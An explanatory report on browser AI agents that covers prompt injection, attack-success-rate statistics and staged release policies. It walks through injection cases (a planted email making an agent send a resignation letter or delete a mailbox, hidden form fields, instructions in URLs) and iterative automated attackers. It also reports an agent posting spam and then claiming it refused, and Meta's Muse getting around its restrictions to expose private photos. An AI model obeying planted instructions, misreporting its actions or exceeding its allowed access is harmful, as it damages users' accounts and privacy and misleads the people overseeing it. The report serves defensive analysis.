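# Limiting the release of AI browser agents: staged access, sensitive sites and trusted users

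## What browser agents do and how a web page can hijack them

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates on a user's behalf. The user asks for a result, such as a grocery order or a restaurant booking, and the agent uses the websites needed to get it. OpenAI released an early consumer version, Operator, in January 2025. Google has since built an agent into Chrome, Perplexity has one in its Comet browser, and Anthropic offers Claude as an extension for existing browsers.

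Browser agents read text written by strangers and act in the user's accounts. An attacker who can get a few sentences into what the agent reads may therefore be able to redirect it. Developers have trained their models to resist such attacks, with partial success. They have also restricted the agents by releasing them to a few people first, keeping them off certain sites, requiring permission for certain actions and limiting the accounts they can reach.

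### The agent's loop

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) describes a browser agent as a loop. Suppose a user types a single request to put the ingredients of a recipe in an online shopping cart. Software around the language model captures the open page, as text or as a screenshot, and sends it to the model along with the request. The model returns an action, such as opening the shop's address or typing "flour" into its search box. The software carries out that action in a browser, then captures the resulting page and sends it to the model. The loop runs until the model signals that the task is complete or that it needs the user.

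Operator worked from screenshots. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes a model that processes the screen's raw pixels, reasons about the next step using earlier screenshots and actions, and clicks, scrolls or types with a virtual mouse and keyboard. Such an agent can use almost any website made for people, because the site's owner does not have to build anything for it.

The model proposes each action, and ordinary code carries it out on the website. In Microsoft's developer guide *Computer use*, for example, the model can propose a click at given screen coordinates, which the developer's own code then performs. The developer can add a fixed rule to that code, such as a list of addresses it will not open, and the rule will apply whatever the model proposes.

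The loop also keeps a record of the user's instructions, what the agent has observed and how it has responded. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this the interaction history in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*. The agent needs it to remember the recipe when it reaches the shop, but it also means that an account number from one site is still available when the agent starts typing on the next.

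### Logged-in sessions, and whose browser it is

Websites recognise a returning user by cookies, small pieces of data that the browser stores and sends back with each request. In a logged-in session, websites treat whoever is using the browser as the signed-in user. An agent in that session needs no password, because the browser sends the user's cookies with the agent's requests. It can read, send and delete the user's email, or order from a shop with the saved card.

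Some sites ask for a fresh code before a sensitive step, but this offers less protection if the code arrives by email. At a conference in August 2026, researchers from the security company Zenity showed that the Claude extension could get into accounts protected this way by waiting for the code to reach the user's inbox (SC Media, *Agentic anarchy*, 2026).

How much an agent can reach depends on where its browser runs. According to *OpenAI's Operator and Computer-Using Agent bring autonomous AI agents closer to reality* in The Decoder, Operator worked in a separate browser window inside ChatGPT and sent its commands to a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. A remote browser like this starts without the cookies on the user's own machine, so the agent has only the sessions that the user opens in that browser.

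Trail of Bits points out in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) that people use their browsers for bank accounts, healthcare portals and social media, and that an agent added to the browser gets the same access. The user's files may be exposed too. In another Zenity demonstration, a malicious calendar invitation led Comet to take over an entire PC, because Comet could read and write local files. Perplexity has since fixed that flaw. Microsoft tells developers to test such agents in a virtual machine or other sandbox, which limits this kind of damage.

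Running the browser remotely does not protect an account that the user has signed in to there. An agent in a signed-in mailbox can do the same things wherever the browser runs, so OpenAI had to add special supervision for Operator on email sites.

Both designs remain in use. OpenAI followed Operator with ChatGPT Atlas, a full browser whose agent acted in the user's own sessions. It then announced in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* that Atlas would stop working on August 9, 2026. Its replacements include a cloud browser for agents and an updated extension for the user's existing browser, according to BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser*.

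### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. The attacker does not need to own a website. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) lists user reviews and third-party content embedded in a page among the possible places for such instructions, and emails and calendar invitations can also carry them.

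The weakness comes from the way language models take in text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts it with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers can stop this by fixing in advance which part of a query is the command, so that the database never executes the rest. A language model has no such division. It receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the web page as one sequence of tokens (word fragments) and predicts what comes next.

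Developers label the parts of that sequence. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer where a passage comes from largely by how it sounds, and that this impression can override the label. Labels and warnings are still worth having, but they do not form a hard security boundary. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes the same point about current practice generally.

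A different architecture might do better. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) trained two open models to take the developer's instructions, the user's input and the model's own output in separate streams, and reported more resistance to injection without any training against attacks. This suggests that combining them in a single stream is part of the problem. But the models were small, with about four and seven billion parameters, and the result doesn't show how well the method would work in a commercial browser agent.

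Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. Hossen retells the original case, in which a compiler had permission to write to a billing file and let its callers name the output file. When a caller gave the billing file's name, the compiler used its own permission to overwrite it. Similarly, a browser agent uses the session's permissions on a target that the hostile page supplies. David C argues that programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable". He advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what the system can do when they happen. He adds that where the remaining risk is intolerable, the task may be a poor use of a language model. This reasoning is the basis for most of the case for restricting browser agents.

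### The resignation letter

OpenAI published a worked example in December 2025, in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*. An attacker sends the user an email containing instructions addressed to the agent. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, and while doing this the agent opens the inbox and reads the attacker's email. It treats the instructions as authoritative and sends a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office reply.

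The attacker in this case was a language model that OpenAI had trained to find prompt injections through reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success). It could test a draft attack on a simulated copy of the agent, read a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the draft several times before choosing a final version. Outsiders do not get those reasoning traces. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against the attacks it had found and released it to all Atlas users. The episode shows that such a hijack was possible, but not how often one would succeed.

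OpenAI's usual advice to users would not have helped much. It recommends specific requests over broad ones such as telling the agent to review the inbox and do whatever is needed, but asking for an out-of-office reply is already specific. It also recommends running the agent without access to the user's accounts where possible, and this task needed the mailbox. Atlas was designed to ask for confirmation before sending an email, but OpenAI does not mention that step in its written account of the demonstration.

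The new training did not end prompt injection, which OpenAI itself wrote is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In August 2026 Zenity's researchers hijacked agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Perplexity with text in calendar invitations, emails and social media posts. Chrome resisted the attacks best, and SC Media reported that only Google had patched every flaw. The other companies said they could not reproduce some of the flaws, had seen them before or did not think them worth fixing.

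### Origins and the same-origin policy

Browsers already have a rule, the same-origin policy, meant to stop one website from reaching into another. An origin is a web address's scheme ("http" or "https"), host (the name of the site) and port (a number that identifies the connection). Two pages share an origin only if all three match, so the "http" and "https" versions of the same page have different origins. A script on a page from one origin cannot read data from a page of another, so a game site in one tab cannot read the bank balance in the next. The policy does not stop a person from copying the balance into the game site, because that person has chosen to do it.

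A browser agent moves data automatically, like a script, but because it reads and types like a person, the browser's same-origin policy does not apply. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) compared seven browsers with built-in agents and found that their makers differed widely in what they let the agent see. According to the University of Washington, where both researchers work, four of the seven browsers opened ways around the policy, and the researchers carried out a working attack on one.

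Browser agents can also leak data without an attacker. Wang and colleagues tested BrowserOS, an open-source browser with an agent, on a page that embedded content from a second site. They asked the agent to summarize the page in a text box, and in every run it copied private data from the embedded site into the box. They saw no such leak when the two sites were on separate pages and neither held planted text.

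Trail of Bits wants developers to extend the same-origin policy to agents, and Google has begun to limit the origins that Chrome's agent may use for a given task. Even a perfect version of these limits would not have stopped the resignation letter, because the hostile email and the outgoing letter were in the same mailbox, which in ordinary webmail means the same origin.

### Three sources of harm

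A hostile page is only one reason a browser agent might do damage. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the product, sorts the risks by whether the user, the model or the website is at fault. A restriction that works against one of these sources can be useless against another.

A user may ask a browser agent to do something harmful, such as order regulated chemicals. OpenAI trained Operator to refuse such requests, blocked sites that could fulfill them, and monitored accounts for abuse. Asking this user to confirm the purchase would not prevent it, because the user wants it to go through.

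The model may also make mistakes when serving an honest user. OpenAI ran Operator without safeguards on 100 typical requests and counted 13 errors. Eight were easy to undo within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. Vetting users would do little to prevent such errors, but asking the user to confirm an action is useful because they know what they meant and can catch the mistake. OpenAI also had Operator refuse some tasks outright, including banking transactions.

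When a website is hostile, the user is honest and the agent might have done the job well if it hadn't read the planted text. OpenAI trained the model to ignore planted instructions and added a second model to pause the agent when something on the screen looked suspicious. It also counted confirmations as "speed bumps" for attackers. But an attacker, unlike a random error, aims for the most damaging action available, so the most important limits against a hostile page are on which sites the agent can open and which accounts it can use.

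OpenAI first gave Operator to a limited group of users, so that it could watch for all three kinds of harm in real use before a wider release. The restrictions that developers have placed on browser agents since then apply at four points:

- Release: a staged release opens the product to a small group first and to more people as evidence about its safety comes in. Trusted-user gating gives access only to people who meet some condition, such as vetting, a low-risk setup or a paid plan.
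- Sites: a site block keeps the agent from opening certain sites or categories of site at all. An ask-first rule makes it get the user's permission before opening a listed site.
- Actions: a task ban rules out a kind of action, such as trading shares, on whatever site it would take place. A confirmation is a pause in which the user approves or refuses one proposed action, and watch mode is OpenAI's rule that the user must keep watching while the agent works on certain sensitive sites.
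- Accounts: logged-out mode runs the agent without the user's saved cookies and accounts. Read-only access lets it see account data without moving money or changing anything.

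## Measuring how often attacks succeed

The attack success rate is the share of test attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. A tester plants instructions in a web page or an email, gives the agent an ordinary task that leads it there, and checks whether the agent follows them.

An agent's final message may not show whether an attack succeeded. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which presents a system for testing AI agents, includes a case in which an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 posted a spam review on a product page and then wrote that it could not help with posting spam. A tester who read only that message would have recorded a refusal. The user was the attacker in that case, but planted instructions raise the same problem.

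Testers can measure the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, and the two can give very different results. In a test from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, attackers succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against the older Opus 4.8, but succeeded at least once in 63% of scenarios.

The attack success rate measures only how often attacks succeed once an agent has encountered them. Anthropic chooses test environments in which the agent always sees the planted text, but a real user may go months without encountering any. Suppose, hypothetically, that agents carry out a million tasks a day and that one task in 10,000 leads to a hostile page. About 11 attacks would succeed each day at a rate of 11.2%, and about one every twelve days at 0.08%. The expected number of successful attacks depends on exposure as much as on the success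 rate, and none of the developers' tests measure exposure.

The attack success rate also counts every success equally, whether the agent deletes a mailbox or posts an unwanted comment. The overall rate can hide large differences between kinds of harm. In *DTap*'s browser tests, attacks on an agent running on GPT-5.4 had success rates between 20% and 87.5% across five categories of risk.

A test includes only the attacks its designers thought to try. *Harness Matters* (2026) separates prompt injection from deceptive web design, in which a page's layout misleads the agent without giving it any instructions. An agent could therefore do well on injection tests and still be misled by a deceptive button. *SPIDES* (2026), which proposes a way to control what information a browser agent can pass between sites, avoids this problem in its evaluation by letting the attacker choose the model's response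 whenever untrusted content reaches the model. This effectively sets the attack success rate at 100% and tests what damage the remaining controls would still prevent.

### Anthropic's tests of August 2025

Anthropic published the first widely discussed attack success rates for a consumer browser agent when it began a small pilot of its Chrome extension. *Piloting Claude in Chrome* describes 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The new safeguards reduced the success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%.

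Anthropic ran all of these tests in "autonomous mode", an experimental setting in which Claude asked for far fewer approvals. In the default setting, Claude asked the user before publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data, so the user could have stopped some attacks that the tests counted as successes. The figures therefore describe the model and its automatic safeguards with little human help.

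In one successful attack, the attacker posed as the user's employer and emailed a request to delete emails for "mailbox hygiene", claiming that no additional confirmation was required. When Claude processed the inbox, it deleted the user's emails without asking, even though only the user should have been able to give permission. With the new safeguards on, Claude identified the same email as a probable phishing attempt and did not delete any emails.

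Anthropic also built a smaller "challenge" set from four types of attack specific to browsers. These included malicious form fields in a page's code that do not appear on screen, and instructions placed in a web address or a tab's title, where an agent may read them but a person probably won't. The new safeguards cut the success rate on this set from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts, so it is hard to judge how reliable the 0% result is. If Anthropic ran each of the 123 cases in the main test once, the margin of error on the 11.2% result is nearly six percentage points in either direction.

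### Why the later figures do not form a series

As of 21 November 2026, Anthropic's help page *Use Claude in Chrome safely* put the attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.8 below 0.08%, more than 140 times lower than the earlier 11.2%. The two rates don't measure how much safer the extension became, because Anthropic had changed the attacks as well as the model and the safeguards.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported results against an automated attacker that tries and combines techniques already known to work, with 100 attempts in each environment. By 2026, it was using 129 environments that it kept out of the model's training. The attacks came from professional red-teamers (people paid to break a system to test it), with ten attempts in each environment.

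| Published | Test | Model | Without the newest safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Not named | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 7.6% | 1.4% |
| July 2026 | Red-teamers' attacks, 10 attempts in each of 129 environments | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026 | Same test | Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% |

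The July 2026 figures in the fourth column are for the model with no added safeguards. Without them, Opus 4.5 scored 8.0% in November 2025 and Opus 4.8 scored 31.5% in the later test. A harder test is a more likely explanation for this roughly fourfold increase than Claude becoming easier to hijack. VentureBeat reports that Sonnet 4.6, which also came after Opus 4.5, scored 50.7% on the 129 environments.

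How effective safeguards appear depends on the attacks used to test them. The safeguards Anthropic launched in August 2025 roughly halved the attack success rate in its own test that month. Against the automated attacker in November, the old safeguards lowered the rate for Sonnet 4 only from 13.8% to 10.7%, while the improved ones lowered it to 2.0%. Comparing the November results with each other is more informative than comparing them with the August results, because the model and the attacker stayed the same.

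It isn't clear which test the help page refers to. Its figure matches the 0.08% for Opus 4.8 in the July 2026 system card, or one success in 1,290 attempts. But the help page describes testing that "combines known effective attack techniques", which sounds more like the automated attacker of November 2025. VentureBeat also reported a rate of 0.5% for the same model with safeguards on, taken from Anthropic's May system card. The rate without safeguards was 31.5% in both cards, so Anthropic probably improved or reconfigured the safeguards in between.

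### How much a zero proves

No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in the 129 environments when Anthropic turned on auto mode, its strongest set of safeguards. Auto mode adds a scanner that looks for planted instructions in what the agent reads and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* points out that this result holds only with auto mode on. Without it, the attack success rate was 3.7% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for the smaller Sonnet 5.

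If attacks succeed in none of 1,290 attempts, their true success rate could still be as high as about 0.23%, at 95% confidence. This figure comes from a statistical rule of thumb, which says that if an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, its probability could still be as high as about 3/*n* at that confidence level. But the test made ten attempts in each of 129 environments, and attempts in the same environment are not really independent. Counting each environment as one trial raises the limit to about 2.3%. Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test.

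The result also applies only to Anthropic's own products. VentureBeat notes that a company building its own agent on a Claude model through Anthropic's API does not get these safeguards automatically. Such a company should start from the attack success rate measured without safeguards, though even that rate may not apply to its agent. According to *Harness Matters*, findings about the security of web agents often hold only for the agent tested.

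Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes its results as similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it covers, but warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

### Other developers and outside tests

When OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model in May 2025, it reported a "base level of susceptibility" of 20%, against 23% for the previous model on the same test (OpenAI, 2025). These rates exclude the effect of Operator's separate screen monitor, which OpenAI considered its primary defence. They are therefore closer to Anthropic's figures without safeguards than to the rate an Operator user would have faced.

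Developers have not agreed on a common test since then. VentureBeat compared their disclosures in spring 2026 and found no two alike. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on connectors, which link a model to outside services such as email, using attacks it already knew. It reported a robustness score of 0.963, down from 0.998 for an earlier model (higher is better). Google claimed stronger resistance for Gemini 3 but gave no number. Meta tested a set of open-source guardrails on 97 tasks from a public benchmark, where they cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%. None of these was a test of a browser agent, so Anthropic's 31.5% looks bad partly because the other developers gave no comparable figure.

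*DTap* provides independent figures for browser agents. Its planted attacks succeeded 42.9% of the time against an agent running on GPT-5.4, compared with 24.8% against one running on the older GPT-5.2. But the researchers built both agents with OpenAI's toolkit for developers, so these are not the rates for ChatGPT's own browser agent, which has monitors and confirmations.

The security company Gray Swan has built a broader benchmark with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and several developers. It uses 1,130 attacks that worked across several models, selected from a public competition in which people tried to trick agents into stealing data, destroying files or making payments. The tasks cover coding, using a computer and calling software tools, so the benchmark is only indirect evidence about browser agents. Anthropic reported that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0%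 chance of succeeding against its Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran this comparison itself and tested its own models without their extra safeguards. It cautioned that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro was not directly comparable, because the competition had included that model.

Outside researchers have also found flaws without calculating an attack success rate. In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested products including Atlas, Comet, Chrome with Gemini and the Claude extension. They explain that when an agent reads both a sensitive page and an advertisement embedded in it, the barrier between the two is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Browsers had enforced that barrier with a fixed rule, but with an agent it can fail some of the time, and the attack success rate is the best available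 estimate of how often.

### What happens when an attacker tries again

A rate per attempt can make an agent look safer than it is against someone who keeps trying. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

At Anthropic's 2025 attack success rate of 11.2%, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 69.5% chance of succeeding at least once. At a rate of 0.08%, the chance is 0.8% after ten attempts and 55% after a thousand. Email costs almost nothing to send, so an attacker could plausibly make a thousand attempts across many inboxes.

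The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the result of one does not affect the next. Readers can check these assumptions against several published tests, which report the success rate both for a single attempt and after many.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
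| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 10 | 98% | 63% |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.7% | 10 | 31% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, and the rest come from Anthropic. All the figures are for models without Anthropic's added safeguards, except that The Decoder describes the attacks on Opus 4.5 as breaking through its safeguards.

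In every row the formula overstates the attacker's chances, because successes cluster in a few environments. The browser test of Opus 5 made ten attempts in each of 129 environments. About 48 of the 1,290 attempts (3.7%) succeeded, all of them in 11 environments, where more than 40% of attempts worked. The clustering was even stronger in a test of computer use with 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, where every success against Opus 5 came from a single scenario.

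This result is reassuring for most users, but some are still at high risk. Almost none of the environments in the test had an attack success rate near the 3.7% average, and an attacker has no reason to choose an average one. An attacker who finds a combination of page and task where the agent is weak can expect to succeed within a few tries.

Attempts against different users are not independent. Anthropic observes that a single piece of planted text on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it. If that text works against one user's agent, it will probably work against many others running the same model with the same settings. The expected number of victims can still be calculated from the average success rate, but the victims come in bursts because most attacks fail against everyone and a few succeed on a large scale.

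### Attackers that learn

The formula can also understate the danger because attackers learn from failure. Wang and colleagues describe how an attacker could adapt an existing automated method called TAP to browser agents. One language model rewrites a draft attack into several variants. The attacker runs each variant against the target, a second language model scores how close the variant came to the goal, and the scores guide the next round of rewriting. The attacker needs to see only the target's behavior, not its internal workings. With this method, the tenth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first.

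OpenAI's automated attacker, which produced the resignation letter, also revises its drafts after trying them on a simulated agent. Unlike TAP, it uses reinforcement learning to change the attacking model itself, so the model gets better from one attack to the next.

OpenAI chose this training method because serious attacks take many steps and their success is clear only at the end. Earlier automated testing had mostly found simple failures, such as a model producing a particular phrase. The trained attacker could lead an agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports.

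Besides retraining the agent, OpenAI uses the records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions it gives the model. It can also imitate techniques seen in real attacks and put them through the same process. OpenAI published no attack success rate from before or after the retraining, so its account shows that the process finds and repairs particular weaknesses, but not how many remain.

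An attacker who practises first may need only one attempt against the real target. Anthropic argues that its tests deliberately favour the attacker, since real attackers do not usually know how their target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This argument is fair for a company's private system but weaker for a consumer product, because an attacker can buy a subscription and rehearse on their own account.

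### Whether a low rate is low enough

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about the security of language models, called Anthropic's 11.2% figure "a catastrophic failure rate" in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025). He wrote that, without completely reliable protection, he had trouble imagining how releasing such a product could be a good idea. He credited Anthropic with the most open-eyed approach he had seen. But Anthropic's default setting relied on users to make good decisions about the risk, and he doubted that ordinary users could.

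Developers say that no single defence has to be perfect. Anthropic trains the model to ignore planted instructions, scans what the agent reads, checks what it is about to do, and asks the user to approve certain actions. If a scanner misses one attack in ten and an action check also misses one in ten, together they let through one in a hundred, provided their misses are unrelated.

Anthropic expects the scanner and the action check in auto mode to fail independently, because one works on incoming text and the other on outgoing actions. This is plausible, but the published evidence is thin, since Anthropic's browser results show only the combined effect. In its other tests, the scanner's effect when used alone varied a lot. It cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09% in coding, but only from 7.14% to 5.11% in computer use. An attack written to look like routine office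 correspondence might get past the scanner, and then past the action check if the action it requests also looks routine.

Willison trusted the user's approval least of all the layers, and Anthropic has since conceded part of his point. In October 2026 it described the protections for Claude Duet, an agent that works in a cloud browser while the user is away. Duet asks the user before actions such as payments, and a separate check outside the main model compares each action with what the user intended. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) quotes the company as calling approval fatigue "a serious issue", because people who get too many requests learn to approve them without reading.

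The newer figures don't meet Willison's standard of complete reliability, because they include one success in 1,290 attempts. A less demanding critic might accept a small success rate for tasks where a hijack would do little harm. In July, Willison (2026) posted a remark by Anthropic's Boris Cherny that Opus 5 was the company's "least prompt injectable model yet". That is a claim about progress, and it leaves open whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

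Developers do not expect to reach complete reliability soon, if at all. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to scams and social engineering, which people have learned to contain but not eliminate. It aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar position that month, based on how language models are designed. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that no browser agent is immune to prompt injection and that even a 1% attack success rate is a meaningful risk.

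Anthropic's help page puts the attack success rate below 0.08% and also strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts, handle legal documents or process medical information.

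## Releasing to a few users first

OpenAI said it began Operator's staged release with a small group because its red-teamers might have missed the worst real-world risks. It had engaged testers in twenty countries to attack the agent, but Operator worked on the live internet, so OpenAI advised them to avoid tasks that could do real harm. For some attacks, the testers built mock websites and mailboxes instead.

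Developers also call products "previews" without limiting who can have them. *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (OpenAI, 2025) announced the browser's worldwide launch on Mac computers and described agent mode, which acts on websites, as a preview. Every Plus, Pro and Business subscriber could use agent mode from the first day. OpenAI told them to expect mistakes and said its safeguards would not stop every attack. Such a warning may make some users more careful, but it does not limit how many people an attack can reach.

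A product can also keep its beta label after general release. In November 2026 Anthropic still described its Chrome extension as "in beta", although it had already declared the product ready for every paying customer in *Claude in Chrome is generally available*.

### Who got access, and when

| Product | First users | Later stages | Condition stated at launch for going wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (OpenAI) | 23 January 2025: Pro subscribers in the US | July 2025: Plus and Team, as ChatGPT agent. August 2025: Enterprise and Edu | Confidence in "its safety and usability at scale" |
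| Claude for Chrome (Anthropic) | 26 August 2025: 1,000 Max subscribers | 16 September: 10,000. 24 November: all Max. 18 December: Pro, Team and Enterprise. 2026: general availability on paid plans | Stronger safeguards, and attack success rates "much closer to zero" |
| Atlas agent mode (OpenAI) | 21 October 2025: Plus, Pro and Business subscribers | Discontinued in 2026 | None |
| Muse (Meta) | 8 September 2026: adults in the US | More than 10 million downloads by November | None |

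OpenAI first released Operator to Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) described plans to add Plus, Team and Enterprise users later. The company expanded to more countries before adding those plans. Wccftech's *OpenAI Rolls Out Operator, Its Advanced AI Agent, To ChatGPT Pro Users* reported that Pro subscribers in Canada, South Korea, the UK and elsewhere had gained access, while OpenAI was still working on access in the EU, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

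On 17 July 2025, OpenAI built Operator's functions into ChatGPT and opened them to Plus and Team subscribers as well as Pro, according to its *ChatGPT agent* (2025). Plus cost $20 a month, a tenth of the price of Pro. Plus and Team subscribers had to wait a few days longer than Pro subscribers, which OpenAI blamed on "higher-than-expected demand", according to BGR's *Demand For ChatGPT Agent Is So High*. BGR's *New ChatGPT Agent AI Is Now Available To Plus Users Worldwide* (2025) reports that OpenAI announced a week after the launch that all three groups had access. Outsiders cannot easily tell a rollout slowed by demand from one slowed for safety, so gradual expansion is weak evidence that a developer is waiting for safety results.

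OpenAI no longer offers Atlas or its agent mode. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* directs users to ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks that has its own browser in the cloud. OpenAI opened this browser to nearly all its paid plans at once but limited what it could do. In July 2026 it worked only on public websites, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. In late August OpenAI let it work on sites that require a login, although Notebookcheck notes that documentation from shortly before had ruled out signing in anywhere. Expanding what an agent can do in steps is also a kind of staged release, and a sensible one, because a hijacked agent can do less damage when it has no accounts to act in.

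Perplexity and Google both started with paying customers. Perplexity released Comet in July 2025 to subscribers of its most expensive plan and to people it invited from a waiting list, then made the browser free to everyone in October. Google introduced auto browse, which lets Gemini act on websites in Chrome, in January 2026 for US subscribers to its AI Pro and Ultra plans.

Anthropic's rollout had the most stages and the smallest first group. It grew from 1,000 users to 10,000 in three weeks, according to Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome Release Notes* (2025). All Max subscribers got access about ten weeks later. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) show that subscribers on all other paid plans got access on 18 December, less than four months after the first 1,000 users.

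### Meta's delay of Muse

Meta held its agent, Muse, back from the public and then released it on a large scale. Muse has its own browser on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud and can connect to a user's email, calendar and payment accounts. A Reuters report in NDTV's *Mata's New AI Agent Can Access Others Apps To Send Emails* quotes Vishal Shah, a Meta vice president, as saying that the company delayed the release in April to make the product more secure. Meta later decided that this work had let Muse "cross the threshold" of its minimum requirements for safety, security, privacy and performance, but it did not say what those requirements were.

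A delay gives the developer time to fix known problems, but it provides no evidence from outside users. Meta relied on its employees to find faults, and they were still finding serious ones in the week of the launch. Some reported that Muse had uploaded sensitive information without permission. In one case, after being asked to identify the toys in pictures of a child's birthday party, it got around its restrictions and exposed a person's private iCloud photos.

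Meta launched Muse anyway, to everyone in the US aged 18 and over, as ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reported. Meta's *Introducing Muse* announced that the agent would be free for most uses, so price did little to slow its spread. Muse had about 2.8 million downloads in two weeks, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*. By then an outside researcher had found a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine and the emails and files stored there. Meta added a clearer safety warning to the app. If Meta had started with 1,000 outside users, the flaw would have put far fewer mailboxes at risk.

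### Anthropic's argument for a pilot

Anthropic has made the fullest public argument for starting with a few users. In August 2025 it wrote that internal tests could not reproduce the requests people make, the websites they visit or the way malicious content appears in practice, and that a pilot would let it observe all three. Anthropic planned to use the findings to improve Claude's training, the classifiers that look for attacks and the permission controls, and to admit more users as the safeguards got stronger. Its argument also depends on a small group limiting the damage while the safeguards are still weak, though Anthropic did not state this.

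The claim about internal tests is well supported. Anthropic's staff had already used early versions of the extension for calendars, expense reports and draft emails, but a company's staff are unlikely to use the web in all the ways its customers do. OpenAI measured Operator's mistakes on 100 requests of the kind it expected people to make, but it had not yet seen what they would actually ask for.

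Muse shows what testing before release can miss. In November 2026 Reuters reported in The Straits Times (*Not a-Muse-d!*) that the agent had reminded a Meta employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, though she did not recall giving it access to other apps. A colleague found that on Android phones Muse had permission by default to read notifications, which can contain the text of private messages. Reuters reproduced the access with help from Signal's staff and the AI Now Institute, a research non-profit. Meta called the cases Reuters raised "isolated incidents" and said Muse can enter other apps only with users' explicit permission.

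Finding this problem required only an Android phone with a messaging app, so a few thousand outside users in a pilot would probably have found it within days, before millions of people had installed the agent.

Small groups of users are good at revealing an agent's mistakes because mistakes are frequent and happen without anyone trying to cause them. When OpenAI ran Operator on 100 requests without safeguards, it counted 13 errors. At that rate, 1,000 users making one request a day would see 130 errors a day. OpenAI estimated that its safeguards, mainly confirmations, cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. If the number of errors fell by the same proportion, a pilot of that size would still produce about 13 a day for the developer to study.

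### How much harm a small group prevents

Attacks are rarer, and they depend on someone planting them. The expected number of hijacks in a year is

users × hostile pages that each user's agent meets in a year × attack success rate.

Developers' tests do not measure the middle term. Suppose, for illustration, that it is 0.1, which means each user's agent encounters one hostile page in ten years. The table uses Anthropic's attack success rates of 11.2%, from the start of its pilot, and 0.08%, from a later, different test.

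| Users | Attack success rate | Expected hijacks a year | Yearly risk to one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.2% | 11 | 1 in 89 |
| 10,000 | 11.2% | 112 | 1 in 89 |
| 10 million | 0.08% | 800 | 1 in 12,500 |

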